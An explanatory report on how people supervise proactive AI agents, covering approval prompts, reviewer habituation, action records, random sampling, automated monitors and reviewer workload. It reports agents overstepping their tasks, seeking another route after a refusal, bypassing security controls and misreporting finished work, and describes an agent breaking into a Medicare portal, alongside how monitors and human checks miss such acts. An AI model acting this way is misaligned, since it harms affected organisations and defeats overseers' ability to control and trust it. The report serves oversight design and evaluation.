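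Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a seriously harmful act that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These were real projects, so the comparison avoids the problem that testers had no stake in the work. But users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so a manager can't use them to estimate how often an agent does serious harm in an ordinary week.

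Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. In October, it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Managers who rely on approval prompts should therefore check that an update hasn't removed them.

### Two independent studies

Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated its experiment, but two independent studies test parts of the same claim. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) directly examines unrequested acts. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a scripted agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions served the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

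Yan compared three ways of giving permission.

| How permission worked | Prompts per person | Unrequested acts stopped | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 18.0 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| A model allowed some actions and referred the rest | 10.0 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| The person set rules in advance (allow, ask or never) | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

These people did far better than Anthropic's testers, although the tasks were different. They made only 18 decisions, and over a third concerned an unrequested act, so they had less time to get bored and more reason to stay alert. The prompts also described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. Programmers often get much less help. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 of 290 reports involved prompts that showed a command without making its effects clear.

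Some of the approvals were sensible. Of the participants who approved every action themselves, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. A participant who wanted the call was entitled to accept it. Yan classed all seven acts as overreach because the assigned tasks didn't call for them, but under the definition used here, an act isn't overreach if the responsible person knowingly accepts it. The 40% that went through therefore overstates the mistakes. Participants did make some mistakes, since about a quarter of outcomes in this group differed from the preferences they had stated beforehand.

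The automated reviewer in the second group referred all seven unrequested acts to a person, but people still approved 46% of them. A warning system can therefore detect every unrequested act and stop only about half of them, because a person makes the final decision and may approve the act.

Participants in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent proposed an act. They then approved 67% of the unrequested acts. Perhaps the rules made them feel that somebody had already screened the requests. Yan recruited some of this group after random assignment had ended, and the gap from the second group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, if the product manager already knows that the agent must never share a designer's unfinished work, she should write "never" in its mandate rather than "ask".

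The second study, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), followed reviewers over a longer period. Over seven months, 400 people each reviewed at least ten sets of code changes from AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in people's earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Comments per review fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews.

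Approval rates may have risen because agents wrote better code, which would make the increase reasonable. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of quality, so they couldn't rule this out. But the changes didn't get smaller, and approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. That looks more like declining scrutiny than better code, though reviewers would also comment less if they had less to criticise.

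Even in their latest reviews, these reviewers approved only 42% of changes outright, a much lower rate than among people answering permission prompts. They could see a finished change and judge whether the project needed it, while a permission prompt shows only one step toward a change. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that an agent's actions may leave no trace in the code it produces, and that little is known about whether careful code reviewers also examine those actions closely.

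### Why people push back on plans

Similarly, users in Anthropic's August data rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, 13 times the rate for individual prompts.

The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users have opinions about plans and act on them. It doesn't show that people catch 13 times as many problems in plans as in actions, because rejecting a plan may often be a way of editing it, for example when the user prefers a different design. Anthropic planted a dangerous command but never a dangerous plan, so we don't know how many bad plans people approve.

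*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 experienced developers who supervised coding agents. The developers set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, watched it run, and reviewed the result. They put a lot of effort into planning because changing a design takes less work than changing finished code. One developer had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave the agent entirely to itself, because it made a technical decision in one part of a project, then forgot it hours later and made a different one.

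Developers also broke large tasks into small pieces so that the agent had fewer decisions to make alone. They rarely watched it work. When they noticed a mistake partway through, some found that correcting the agent didn't help, and they had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. This is another reason to settle the purpose before the work begins.

However, developers often treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. One said he looked only at the plan and the result, and didn't care what happened in between. Others relied on passing tests or a quick look through the changes, and several trusted the agent more when they knew less about the subject. These shortcuts save time, but relying on the plan works only if the agent follows it. A developer who approves a good plan and then reads the agent's summary may never find out that the agent also deleted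 some files.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, like the researchers. The participants mostly gave their agents small tasks, so watching an agent work may matter more now that agents handle longer ones. The study can't show how common each shortcut is. But the participants were experienced and used agents heavily, so a product manager with less technical knowledge will probably rely on the plan at least as much as they did.

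### Keeping reviewers alert

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that these habits are a predictable result of how companies build agents. Users have to do their own work while supervising the agent. The agent produces more text than they can read, so they fall back on quick judgements. As the agent takes over more of the work, users also get less practice at it and become worse at spotting mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the better a system works, the less prepared its operator is when it fails.

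Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to train later models or to judge how well an agent performs. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, a model may learn to write plans that are easy to approve, which would make reviewers even less careful.

The interviews and code reviews provide reasonable support for the early steps of this argument. The evidence on declining skill comes largely from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and may not apply to a manager who approves calendar changes. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues present it as one.

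They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns documents for the user to assess, they reply, but an agent asks the user to authorise actions while a longer plan is in progress. Anthropic's February study suggests that people do adapt, by approving fewer individual steps and interrupting more often, but it is not known whether they catch more mistakes that way.

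Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies but don't test them. Other studies provide some evidence, though little of it is direct.

| Remedy | What the product team could do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Add friction before important decisions | The manager writes down what she would do before she sees the agent's suggestion | Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance |
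| Ask for fewer, better-chosen decisions | The agent presents related steps together | Users reject far more plans than prompts, but Yan's advance rules cut prompts without improving protection |
| Measure how people review | A colleague plants a few known errors among the agent's requests | Anthropic's planted command revealed weak attention, but nobody tested whether telling people their results improves it |
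| Train and practise | The manager sometimes plans a release without the agent | The support comes from other kinds of automation and AI use |
| Limit long stretches of reviewing | Two people take turns approving requests | Refusals fell as prompts accumulated, but Anthropic didn't test whether a break restores attention |
| Separate the roles | Somebody who gains nothing from a yes approves costly acts | None of these studies tested it |

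Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and a company could use the results in performance reviews. A manager who expects this might reject harmless requests just to look vigilant. The product team should agree beforehand that the results will be used only to decide how much it asks of each reviewer.

For a small team, the easiest remedy is probably to remove approval requests that don't need a decision. If the manager has approved 300 private agendas and would approve the next one without reading it, her approval adds almost no protection. She should either let the agent write agendas without approval or stop it from writing them, and keep her attention for requests she might refuse.

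### When nobody asked for the work

Approving one step at a time works particularly badly for an agent that starts its own work. Suppose the product team's agent reads about the failing login fix and decides to postpone the release. It asks to read ten calendars, create a meeting on Monday, cancel the one on Thursday and post a note. Even if postponing the release is a mistake, the manager could check all four prompts carefully and find nothing wrong, because each is a sensible step in moving a meeting and none of them includes the decision to postpone.

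When an agent acts without being asked, a manager who sees only its steps has to work out their purpose, because she didn't set it. She can judge the purpose more easily if the agent gives her a plan that states it. For example, if the agent plans to postpone a release because a fix isn't holding, she can compare this with what she knows, including her promise to deliver to a customer on Friday, without understanding how the calendar software works.

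*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that an agent can stay within its permissions and still go beyond its task. For example, a product team might let an agent move meetings but not change an app's release date. If the team has to meet before it can release the app, moving that meeting from Thursday to Monday can still delay the release.

Refusing a step may not stop an agent from pursuing its goal. The same study found that agents are designed to look for another route when someone denies a request. If the manager refuses to let the agent cancel Thursday's meeting, it may message the two designers and suggest that they skip the meeting. That is helpful when the goal came from her, because she still wants the result. But when the agent chose the goal, she may have meant "don't postpone the release", while the agent understood only "don't cancel this event", so she needs a way to refuse the goal itself.

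An agent that starts its own work may never present a plan. A coding agent usually plans after a person makes a request and before it changes anything. A proactive agent has no request to trigger that planning, and its first steps may be harmless ones, such as reading calendars, that need no approval. In Anthropic's Claude Tag illustration, for example, the two engineers hear of the investigation only after it has begun. By the time the agent requests approval, it may have done most of the work, and refusing can feel like wasting it.

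The team can require a plan for any unrequested task that will affect other people. The agent may read and prepare privately, but it should state its purpose before the first step that others will notice. It should ask again before doing anything outside the plan. Approval for a new meeting time, for example, doesn't cover an email to the client. Software other than the agent should enforce that limit where possible, and an automated monitor can help, since the interviews suggest that people won't check whether the agent kept to its plan.

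For an act with only one step, the approval request has to do the work of the plan. A bad request for the postponed meeting might look like this:

> Allow `update_event` (ID 48213, start 2026-11-16 10:00)?
>
> Allow / Always allow / Deny

The manager can't tell from this that the event is the release meeting, that nobody asked for the change or that it would delay the app. "Always allow" also invites her to give up every future decision of this kind in order to get rid of one prompt. A better request for the same act would be:

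> **Postpone the release by moving Thursday's meeting to Monday at 10 a.m.? Nobody has asked for this.**
>
> **Why:** An engineer wrote on Wednesday that the login fix isn't holding (link). The tester wrote that she can't sign off this week (link).
>
> **Not known:** whether anyone outside the team expects the release on Friday.
>
> **Effect:** The app can't go out on Friday, and ten people get a notice. The agent won't contact the client.
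>
> **Undo:** Easy today, harder once people have rearranged their week.
>
> **No answer by 5 p.m.:** The meeting stays on Thursday.
>
> Postpone / Keep Thursday / Keep Thursday and drop the subject

The better request is about 100 words long and takes around 25 seconds to read. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each decision when they approved every action, which is enough time to read roughly 32 words. The first line therefore has to state the real decision and that nobody requested it. If an agent sent 100 words about every private agenda, the manager would just learn to skim.

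The links let the manager check the agent's reasons, which matters because a well-written reason can persuade a reviewer even when it is false. Anthropic removes Claude's own explanations from the input to its automated check so that a persuasive one can't cause a bad decision. A manager still needs some explanation, because she made no request that she could compare the action with. But she can open the tester's message and see whether the tester "can't sign off this week" because the app is broken or because of a holiday.

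The line about what information the agent lacks is the hardest to get right, because an agent can't list a customer it has no information about. But it can name the kind of fact that would change the answer. The manager knows about the Friday delivery, and a question about outside expectations could remind her of it before she decides.

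## Checking afterwards what the agent did

Some mistakes will get past any approval step. Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and the automated check stopped 89%. An agent that has earned more freedom also does many things that nobody approves in advance. Reviewers have to find any overreach afterwards, and because they didn't order the work, they first have to find out why the agent did it.

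### What a record should contain

A reviewer needs to know what triggered the act, what intent the agent inferred, what authority it relied on, what it did, what effects followed and how to undo them. Suppose the product team's agent postpones the release without asking. A useful record might look like this:

| | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Wednesday 11 November, 2.10 p.m.: an engineer writes that the login fix isn't holding (link). 2.25 p.m.: the tester writes that she can't sign off this week (link). | Chat log |
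| Inferred intent | The team wants to postpone the release. Nobody asked for this. The agent didn't check whether anyone outside the team expects the app on Friday. | The agent, before it acted |
| Authority | "May move routine team meetings", from the product manager, 2 November (link). | Permission file |
| Action | 2.31 p.m.: moved the release meeting from Thursday at 3 p.m. to Monday at 10 a.m. and posted a note in the team chat. | Calendar and chat logs |
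| Effects | Ten people got a notice. The app can't go out on Friday. | Calendar log for the notices, the agent for the rest |
| Undo | Restore the Thursday time (button) and post a correction. All ten people were still free then at 2.31 p.m. | Calendar log |

The agent exceeded its authority. The product manager let it move routine meetings, but moving this one changes the release date, and the agent may only suggest changes to that date. If the record contained only the trigger and the action, she would see a calendar change with two good reasons behind it and might miss the mistake.

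The right-hand column separates what other software logged from what the agent wrote. The calendar can show that the meeting moved, but only the agent can supply the inferred intent. The agent should record that intent before acting, because it's easy to fit an explanation to a result afterwards. Even an explanation recorded beforehand doesn't prove what caused the act, so the reviewer should open the links.

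A record's entry on an action's effects goes out of date quickly. If a designer promises her free Thursday afternoon to another team, the "undo" button will still work, but using it will cause a scheduling clash. People affected by an action should therefore be able to add to its record. The record also needs enough detail to restore the previous version. That detail would have given Team Agent's users the rollback they wanted.

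### What users complain about

Agents' own reports are often part of the problem. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examined 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, for cases where an agent had carried out delegated work in a way its user didn't expect. A bug that the agent couldn't fix didn't count, but a false claim to have fixed it did. After the researchers built a list of failure types, a language model searched all the posts and found 6,623 instances in 4,367 of them.

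The list has 23 categories in seven groups. The largest group, with 29.0% of instances, covers agents that keep running without making progress, waste resources or stop too early. Departures from instructions or plans make up 26.8%, misreporting 17.3% and misjudged authority 15.7%. The rest are social lapses such as flattery (6.8%), exposure of information (2.5%) and work that passes a check but misses its purpose (1.9%).

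Misjudged authority and misreporting matter most to a reviewer of unrequested acts.

| Group | What the agent does | Instances | Share of all instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Works outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Authority | Takes a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Authority | Bypasses a security control | 88 | 1.3% |
| Authority | Asks when it should have gone ahead | 81 | 1.2% |
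| Authority | Leaves its role, for example by editing when the user wanted advice | 52 | 0.8% |
| Authority | Gives other agents too much work or access | 42 | 0.6% |
| Misreporting | Misreports what it did | 679 | 10.3% |
| Misreporting | Misstates the condition of files or systems | 213 | 3.2% |
| Misreporting | Misstates which tools it has | 204 | 3.1% |
| Misreporting | Cites a source that doesn't support it | 52 | 0.8% |

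Asking too often is the opposite of overreach. Without it, exceeding authority accounts for 14.4% of instances.

One user discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had changed them all. A participant in the researchers' follow-up study now checks every change to the code before accepting it, instead of relying on the agent's summary. Mittal and colleagues recommend that products show evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots or short replays. They also recommend arranging this evidence by goal, because a raw log of every step takes too long to read.

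All these percentages are shares of complaints, so a manager can't conclude that an agent oversteps in 14.4% of its acts, or even in 14.4% of its failures. Most importantly, people don't post about overreach they never noticed. They also tend to post about memorable trouble, and about three-quarters of the posts that described a failure came from three communities focused on coding. In a check against human readers, the language model missed about a third of the failures.

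### Severe failures may be harder to notice

Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 people who used agents heavily. Each person read short scenarios illustrating five of the 23 categories and rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the categories, the correlation between the two ratings was −0.61, so people generally expected more serious failures to be harder to notice.

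Bypassing a security control had the highest severity rating, at 4.24 out of 5. It was also among the failures that people expected to miss, along with taking consequential steps without asking and falsely reporting that work was finished. This is plausible because a disabled security check may sit in a file that nobody opens, whereas flattery appears in the reply that the user is already reading.

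The survey measured expectations, not how often people catch each failure. Unfamiliarity could explain part of the pattern. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than did people who had only imagined it, and as easier to notice than did people who only found it plausible. Only 5 of 17 raters had come across a bypassed control, so most were imagining one. But people can't report failures they missed, so hidden failures will look rarer than they are. The sample was also small, with 14 to 17 raters per category, and 45% of participants worked in software engineering.

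The survey gives managers another reason not to rely on memory. When the researchers asked 73 participants to recall an agent failing them, only 36 described a specific failure of the kind the researchers meant, and their answers covered only 14 categories. After participants read the 23 scenarios, at least one person recognised each scenario from experience. A manager who asks "Has the agent done anything it shouldn't?" may therefore hear nothing. She would probably learn more by asking about specific failures, such as whether the agent has edited a document that someone didn't expect it to touch.

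### Regret without an error

Users can also regret an agent's action even when the agent made no error, because they wouldn't have authorised it. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) call this "delegation regret" in *Assistant or Actor?*. They had 20 computer science students complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, including comparing internships, planning a schedule and emailing a professor.

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students complained about this. On a five-point scale, they rated the email task 3.70 for success. Their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for that task and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four.

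The task was to draft and send the email, so sending it wasn't strictly an unrequested act. One student admitted telling the agent to send it but still thought a person should have reviewed it first. Saving the schedule as a file is a better example of an unrequested act. The agent also showed the schedule in the chat, and eight of the 20 students were surprised to find the file. The file was harmless, but it could cause discomfort because the agent hadn't mentioned it.

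The evidence for regret is weaker than the name suggests. Pochampally and colleagues didn't ask students about regret directly, but inferred it from their comments and ratings. The email task also had the lowest success score, so some of the dissatisfaction may have been with the email itself. The agent worked with a test account and fictional documents, so no student's real professor received anything.

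The idea is still useful for review because it shows why a reviewer should judge the result separately from the agent's authority to act. Suppose the agent is only allowed to suggest merging duplicate tickets, but it merges 20 pairs, all correctly. A reviewer who checks only whether the tickets were duplicates will record 20 successes, and the agent may be given more freedom because of acts that should have reduced it. If the people who filed the tickets are glad that the agent merged them, the manager can change the permission, but she should do so openly.

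Pochampally and colleagues suggest keeping a running log of every file an agent opens or changes, so that users can see side effects without approving each one. They also warn that people will ignore a log with too much detail.

### What a random sample can find

If each record takes a minute to read, a manager would need just over six hours in a month of 20 working days to check all of the illustrative agent's 18.5 acts a day. She could save most of that time by checking a random sample. Suppose 1% of the agent's acts are overreach and she checks 50. The chance that all 50 are within bounds is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, so she would find at least one case of overreach only 39% of the time.

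A manager may not recognise overreach every time she sees it. If 1% of an agent's actions overreach and she notices only half of those she checks, each random check has a 0.5% chance of revealing overreach. The chance that 50 checks reveal at least one case is then 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or 22%. This chance is much higher for common problems than for rare ones.

| Share of acts that are overreach | Chance that 50 checks find at least one | If the reviewer notices half |
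|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 72% |
| 1% | 39% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.25% |

Sampling works well for common errors. If the agent wrongly labels one ticket in 20, 50 checks will probably reveal it, and the team can fix the cause without finding every bad label. But a clean sample is only weak evidence that there are no rarer problems. By the 3/*n* rule, the manager would need about 300 checks to have a 95% chance of finding overreach that occurs in 1% of cases.

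A rare, grave act is a different problem, because the manager needs to find the act itself, not just estimate a rate. Suppose the agent sends one disastrous client email among its 370 acts in a month. A sample of 50 acts will include that email less than 14% of the time. If the reviewer recognises only half of the overreach she reads, her chance of catching it is under 7%, and the survey ratings suggest that she may do worse with the gravest acts. Even finding the email wouldn't help much, because the client would already have read it.

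The team should check every act of a kind that could do serious harm and a sample of the rest. It should sort acts by type, such as contacting a client or deleting a file, not by how important the agent considered them. Software should choose the sample, because a manager who picks the records that look odd will mostly find the errors that are easy to see.

### Finding where a long task went wrong

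Sampling checks each act separately, but in a long task an early mistake can affect everything that follows. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. For each run they recorded where the error entered, how it spread, whether anything contradicted it, how the agents responded, and what would have stopped it.

The typical error entered 18% of the way through a run, and the typical gap before it became visible was 67% of the run. In a run of 33 steps, that means an error at about step 6 and another 22 steps or so before it showed. A reviewer who starts from the bad result and works backwards may well stop too soon. In 37 of 88 runs, Wang and colleagues placed the origin before the step that human labellers had earlier marked as decisive. (The labellers had looked for the step whose correction would have prevented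 the failure, which needn't be where the error began.)

In 72% of the failed runs, the agents had information that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, or nearly two-thirds of all the failures, no agent acted on it. The trigger in an action record is therefore only part of the evidence. The product team's agent might cite two messages in favour of postponing but omit a client thread it had also read that mentioned delivery on Friday. An agent that overlooked the thread can't be relied on to list it, so a reviewer or a separate model should search for evidence against the action.

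Only a few entries in a long log may matter. In one run at a simulated software company, a user asked an agent to get the location of some code from a colleague called Alex Turner. The agent instead renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent. A reviewer who read those two entries first would have found the problem almost at once.

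Restoring an agent to an earlier state doesn't always fix what went wrong. With the renamed account, it would have erased the agent's belief that it had asked Alex, but not the new name. Across the study, restoring the agent would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the error lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. The product team could have the same problem. If the manager only moves the release meeting back to Thursday, the agent still has two messages suggesting that the team wants to postpone, and it may move the meeting again. She also needs to tell it that the tester is on leave and that a colleague will sign off.

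A reviewer should also confirm that the agent produced the output. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter shut down the lead agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

That count came from a simple text search, but the other findings depend on Claude's judgement. Claude annotated every run and rated its confidence as high in only 38. The study included only failed runs, so it can't show how often successful runs contain ignored warnings. In most of the tasks, somebody had given the agent a question to answer, but an agent that chooses its own task could go wrong earlier, by choosing one that nobody wants.

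### What automated monitors add

An automated monitor can check every action rather than a sample, and it can intervene before the work is finished. Developers began with monitors that judge one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) explains why the company no longer considers that sufficient. An internal model designed to work alone for very long periods took unwanted actions that OpenAI's earlier tests had missed. In one case, the model was told to post its results only in Slack, but it also published them on a public website. OpenAI paused access to the model and changed its safeguards.

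OpenAI found that a sequence of steps can produce a result nobody would approve even when each step looks acceptable, as with the steps that postponed the release. Its new monitor follows the whole sequence. It can pause the session and alert the user, who then decides whether to let the model continue.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one of the misses, the model tried without good reason to get into computers that other employees were using, which some managers might consider more serious. The test also favoured the new safeguards, because OpenAI had redesigned them in response to incidents like these. The post doesn't include a miss rate. OpenAI has seen no serious evasion since it restored access,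 but it wouldn't know about any that both the monitor and everyone else overlooked.

Monitors also raise false alarms. OpenAI deliberately made its first version cautious and has been adjusting it to interrupt people less. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of overreach and wrongly flags 5% of proper acts. If 1% of 370 acts in a month were overreach, it would raise about 22 alerts, only three of them justified. A manager who has dismissed a dozen false alerts may dismiss a real one too. Even a correct alert may not lead to a fix. In Wang and colleagues' failed runs, something flagged a problem 31% of the time, but no response removed the underlying error.

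Proactive agents are especially hard to monitor because the monitor has no request to compare the work with. OpenAI's monitor looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary, but postponing the release breaks no constraint unless the team has written one down. Anthropic's automated check had a related weakness, since it sometimes treated the user as having agreed to something when they hadn't. The product team can help by giving the monitor its permission file, so the monitor can compare "may move routine team meetings" with what the agent is about to do. The monitor still won't have a record of a promise that the product manager made to a customer by phone.

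### How a breach went unreported for 12 weeks

Detecting an unrequested act, reporting it and reversing it are separate jobs, and any of them can fail even if the others succeed. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. When it couldn't get some of the data it wanted, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened non-public files. The Australian government believes that the agent didn't access personal information. Nobody had asked the agent to do more than research, so the break-in was plainly overreach.

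| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 85 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 89 |

OpenAI took 54 days to detect the breach. It had the evidence all along, but didn't go back through the old runs until after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't learn of that attack until a week after it happened. Searching so late is expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* put the cost of OpenAI's wider review at more than $500,000 a day, for about 50 petabytes of data. By then the company had notified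 more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents.

Services Australia didn't detect the breach itself. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that it might never have become known without the company's email. Managers therefore can't count on the people an agent affects to complain.

OpenAI took another 30 days to report, and TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) describes the prime minister's anger at the delay. Kwon explained that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he told the hearing that the company had learned to inform people even when its information was incomplete.

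Sending a report doesn't mean that the right person reads it. OpenAI wrote to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in parliament, shows that the email went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. An agent that posts "release meeting moved" in a busy channel could fail in the same way, because the product manager may be the last of the ten to see it.

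Governments have mostly tried to speed up reporting. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, or two days for the worst, while no US law required OpenAI to disclose such cases (Fortune, September 2026). In November, Australia accepted a recommendation to make immediate reporting mandatory. The government's announcement included no deadlines or penalties and didn't define when a model is out of control (Infobae, *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA*, 2026).

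A reporting deadline could have shortened the 30 days between finding the breach and reporting it, but not the 54 days before it was found. Faster detection needs something like the live monitoring that OpenAI has since introduced for its tests. Kwon said this monitoring let the company tell the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours.

The agent's actions could only be partly reversed. Services Australia was already strengthening the portal on 14 September, and the small test file that the agent left on the server can be deleted, but neither step undoes the copying of the non-public files. The agency also couldn't start repairs until it knew about the breach, so for 12 weeks anyone else could have found the same weakness. OpenAI had a similar problem with the results its model published. The company quickly withdrew them, but other researchers had already seen them,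 and six later record-breaking entries in the same contest cited them.

The product team will have much smaller incidents, but it can still give each job to a named person. If the agent merges two tickets wrongly, the tester might find the mistake, tell the engineers who wrote the tickets, and restore both. She should tell the engineers straight away, before anyone has worked out why the agent did it, because one of them may be about to start work from the merged ticket.

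## How many agents one manager can supervise

Approving plans, answering an agent's questions and reading its records all take time from the same working day. For checks on individual acts, whether before or after they happen, the review load is

*review load* = *acts per day* × *share checked* × *minutes per check*.

The illustrative agent takes 18.5 unrequested actions a day. The product manager can read the record of one action in about a minute, but a full check, which includes opening the links and working out whether anybody wanted the action, might take three. Checking every action this way would take the manager about 55 minutes a day for each agent, so two hours of review would cover two agents.

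If she checks only a quarter of the acts, each agent takes 14 minutes and she can cover eight in the same two hours. But eight agents produce 148 acts a day, so she still sees only 37, the same number as with two agents, and misses the other 111. If 1% of acts are overreach, about one case every working day will be among the acts she doesn't check, and she may also fail to recognise some among those she does.

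Shortening each check is a better way to let the manager supervise more agents, if the team can do it. If a clearer record cut each check from three minutes to two, she could cover three agents and still see everything.

### Lessons from people who operate several robots

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich worked on a similar problem in the early 2000s, for people who operate several robots at once. In their model, a robot needs some of the operator's attention (the interaction time), and then works alone until its performance falls too far (the neglect time). The number of robots one person can handle is the fan-out:

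*fan-out* = (*neglect time* + *interaction time*) / *interaction time*.

A robot that needs one minute of attention and then works alone for four has a fan-out of five, meaning one person can operate five of them. The product team's agent acts about once every 26 minutes in an eight-hour day, and each act takes three minutes to check, so its fan-out is 8.6. A manager who did nothing but review could supervise at most eight such agents, and one who can spare a quarter of her day could supervise two.

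In practice the gains run out sooner than the formula suggests. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a study by Olsen and Wood in which people directed simulated robots in a search. Adding robots beyond about eight brought diminishing returns, though the number probably depends heavily on the task. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one operator guided four robots in parallel. Twenty scenes needed at most 25 minutes of the operator's time, compared with 100 minutes when the robots worked one after another. But planning took slightly longer and the robots succeeded less often.

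Time spent intervening is a poor measure of how much attention a fleet needs. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes a 60-minute competition run in which one person supervised four robots underground. The supervisor steered a robot by hand only nine times, four of them at launch, and spent the rest of the hour monitoring, which included watching live video and reviewing what the robots reported finding. In *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021), a team planned for very little human involvement, then added manual controls after field trials. Its supervisor had noticed that robots sometimes reported the wrong objects or locations, and had substantially more work as the fleet grew.

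The analogy with robots fails in one important respect, because a proactive agent decides how much work it does. Robot operators set the goals, so they largely decide how much there is to supervise. Neglecting a robot makes the job take longer, as *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) notes of early experiments by Goodrich and colleagues, but a neglected agent keeps acting and its unchecked actions accumulate.

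The number of actions to check can rise even if the team adds no agents. If the team connects its agent to more channels, as in the earlier example, the agent takes 30 actions a day instead of 18.5. Checking them all takes 91 minutes instead of 55, so the manager can no longer check two such agents in the two hours available.

Agents can also set each other off. Suppose eight agents share a workspace, and every act by one of them is a new moment for the other seven to consider. If each agent wrongly responds to 5% of these, its daily number of acts, *x*, satisfies

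*x* = 18.5 + 0.05 × 7*x*,

which gives 28.5. The eight agents would produce 228 acts a day between them instead of 148. With 21 agents, each act would trigger one more on average, and the volume would have no stable level. A team can prevent this by having its agents ignore one another's posts unless a person replies to them.

A daily cap on unrequested acts restores some of the control that a robot operator has. If each check takes three minutes, a manager who spends two hours a day on checks can check 40 acts, however many agents share that total.

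### Why reviewers need spare time

Two agents produce 37 acts on an average day, and the manager has time for 40. If the acts arrive at random, more than 40 will arrive on about 28% of days, and the excess carries over to the next morning.

Queueing theory shows how quickly such delays grow. Let *u* be the share of a reviewer's time that checks take up, and *m* the average length of a check. In the simplest standard model, where acts arrive at random and the length of checks varies a good deal, the average wait before a check begins is

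*wait* = *m* × *u* / (1 − *u*).

If a reviewer is busy half the time, each act waits three minutes for review. The wait rises to 27 minutes if the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, because a reviewer can clear a backlog only in spare time and now has hardly any.

Acts that arrive in bursts wait longer to be checked. A common approximation multiplies the wait by a factor that depends on how uneven the arrivals and the checks are. In the last column below, arrivals are uneven enough to make that factor 2.5. The reviewer in this example spends eight hours a day checking acts and does no other work in that time.

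| Agents | Share of time in use | Average wait, random arrivals | Average wait, bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46% | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 6 | 69% | 7 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 7 | 81% | 13 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 8 | 93% | 37 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 9 | 104% | The backlog keeps growing | The backlog keeps growing |

Adding an eighth agent increases the work by a seventh but almost triples the average wait. These are long-run averages, so a single day could be much better or worse.

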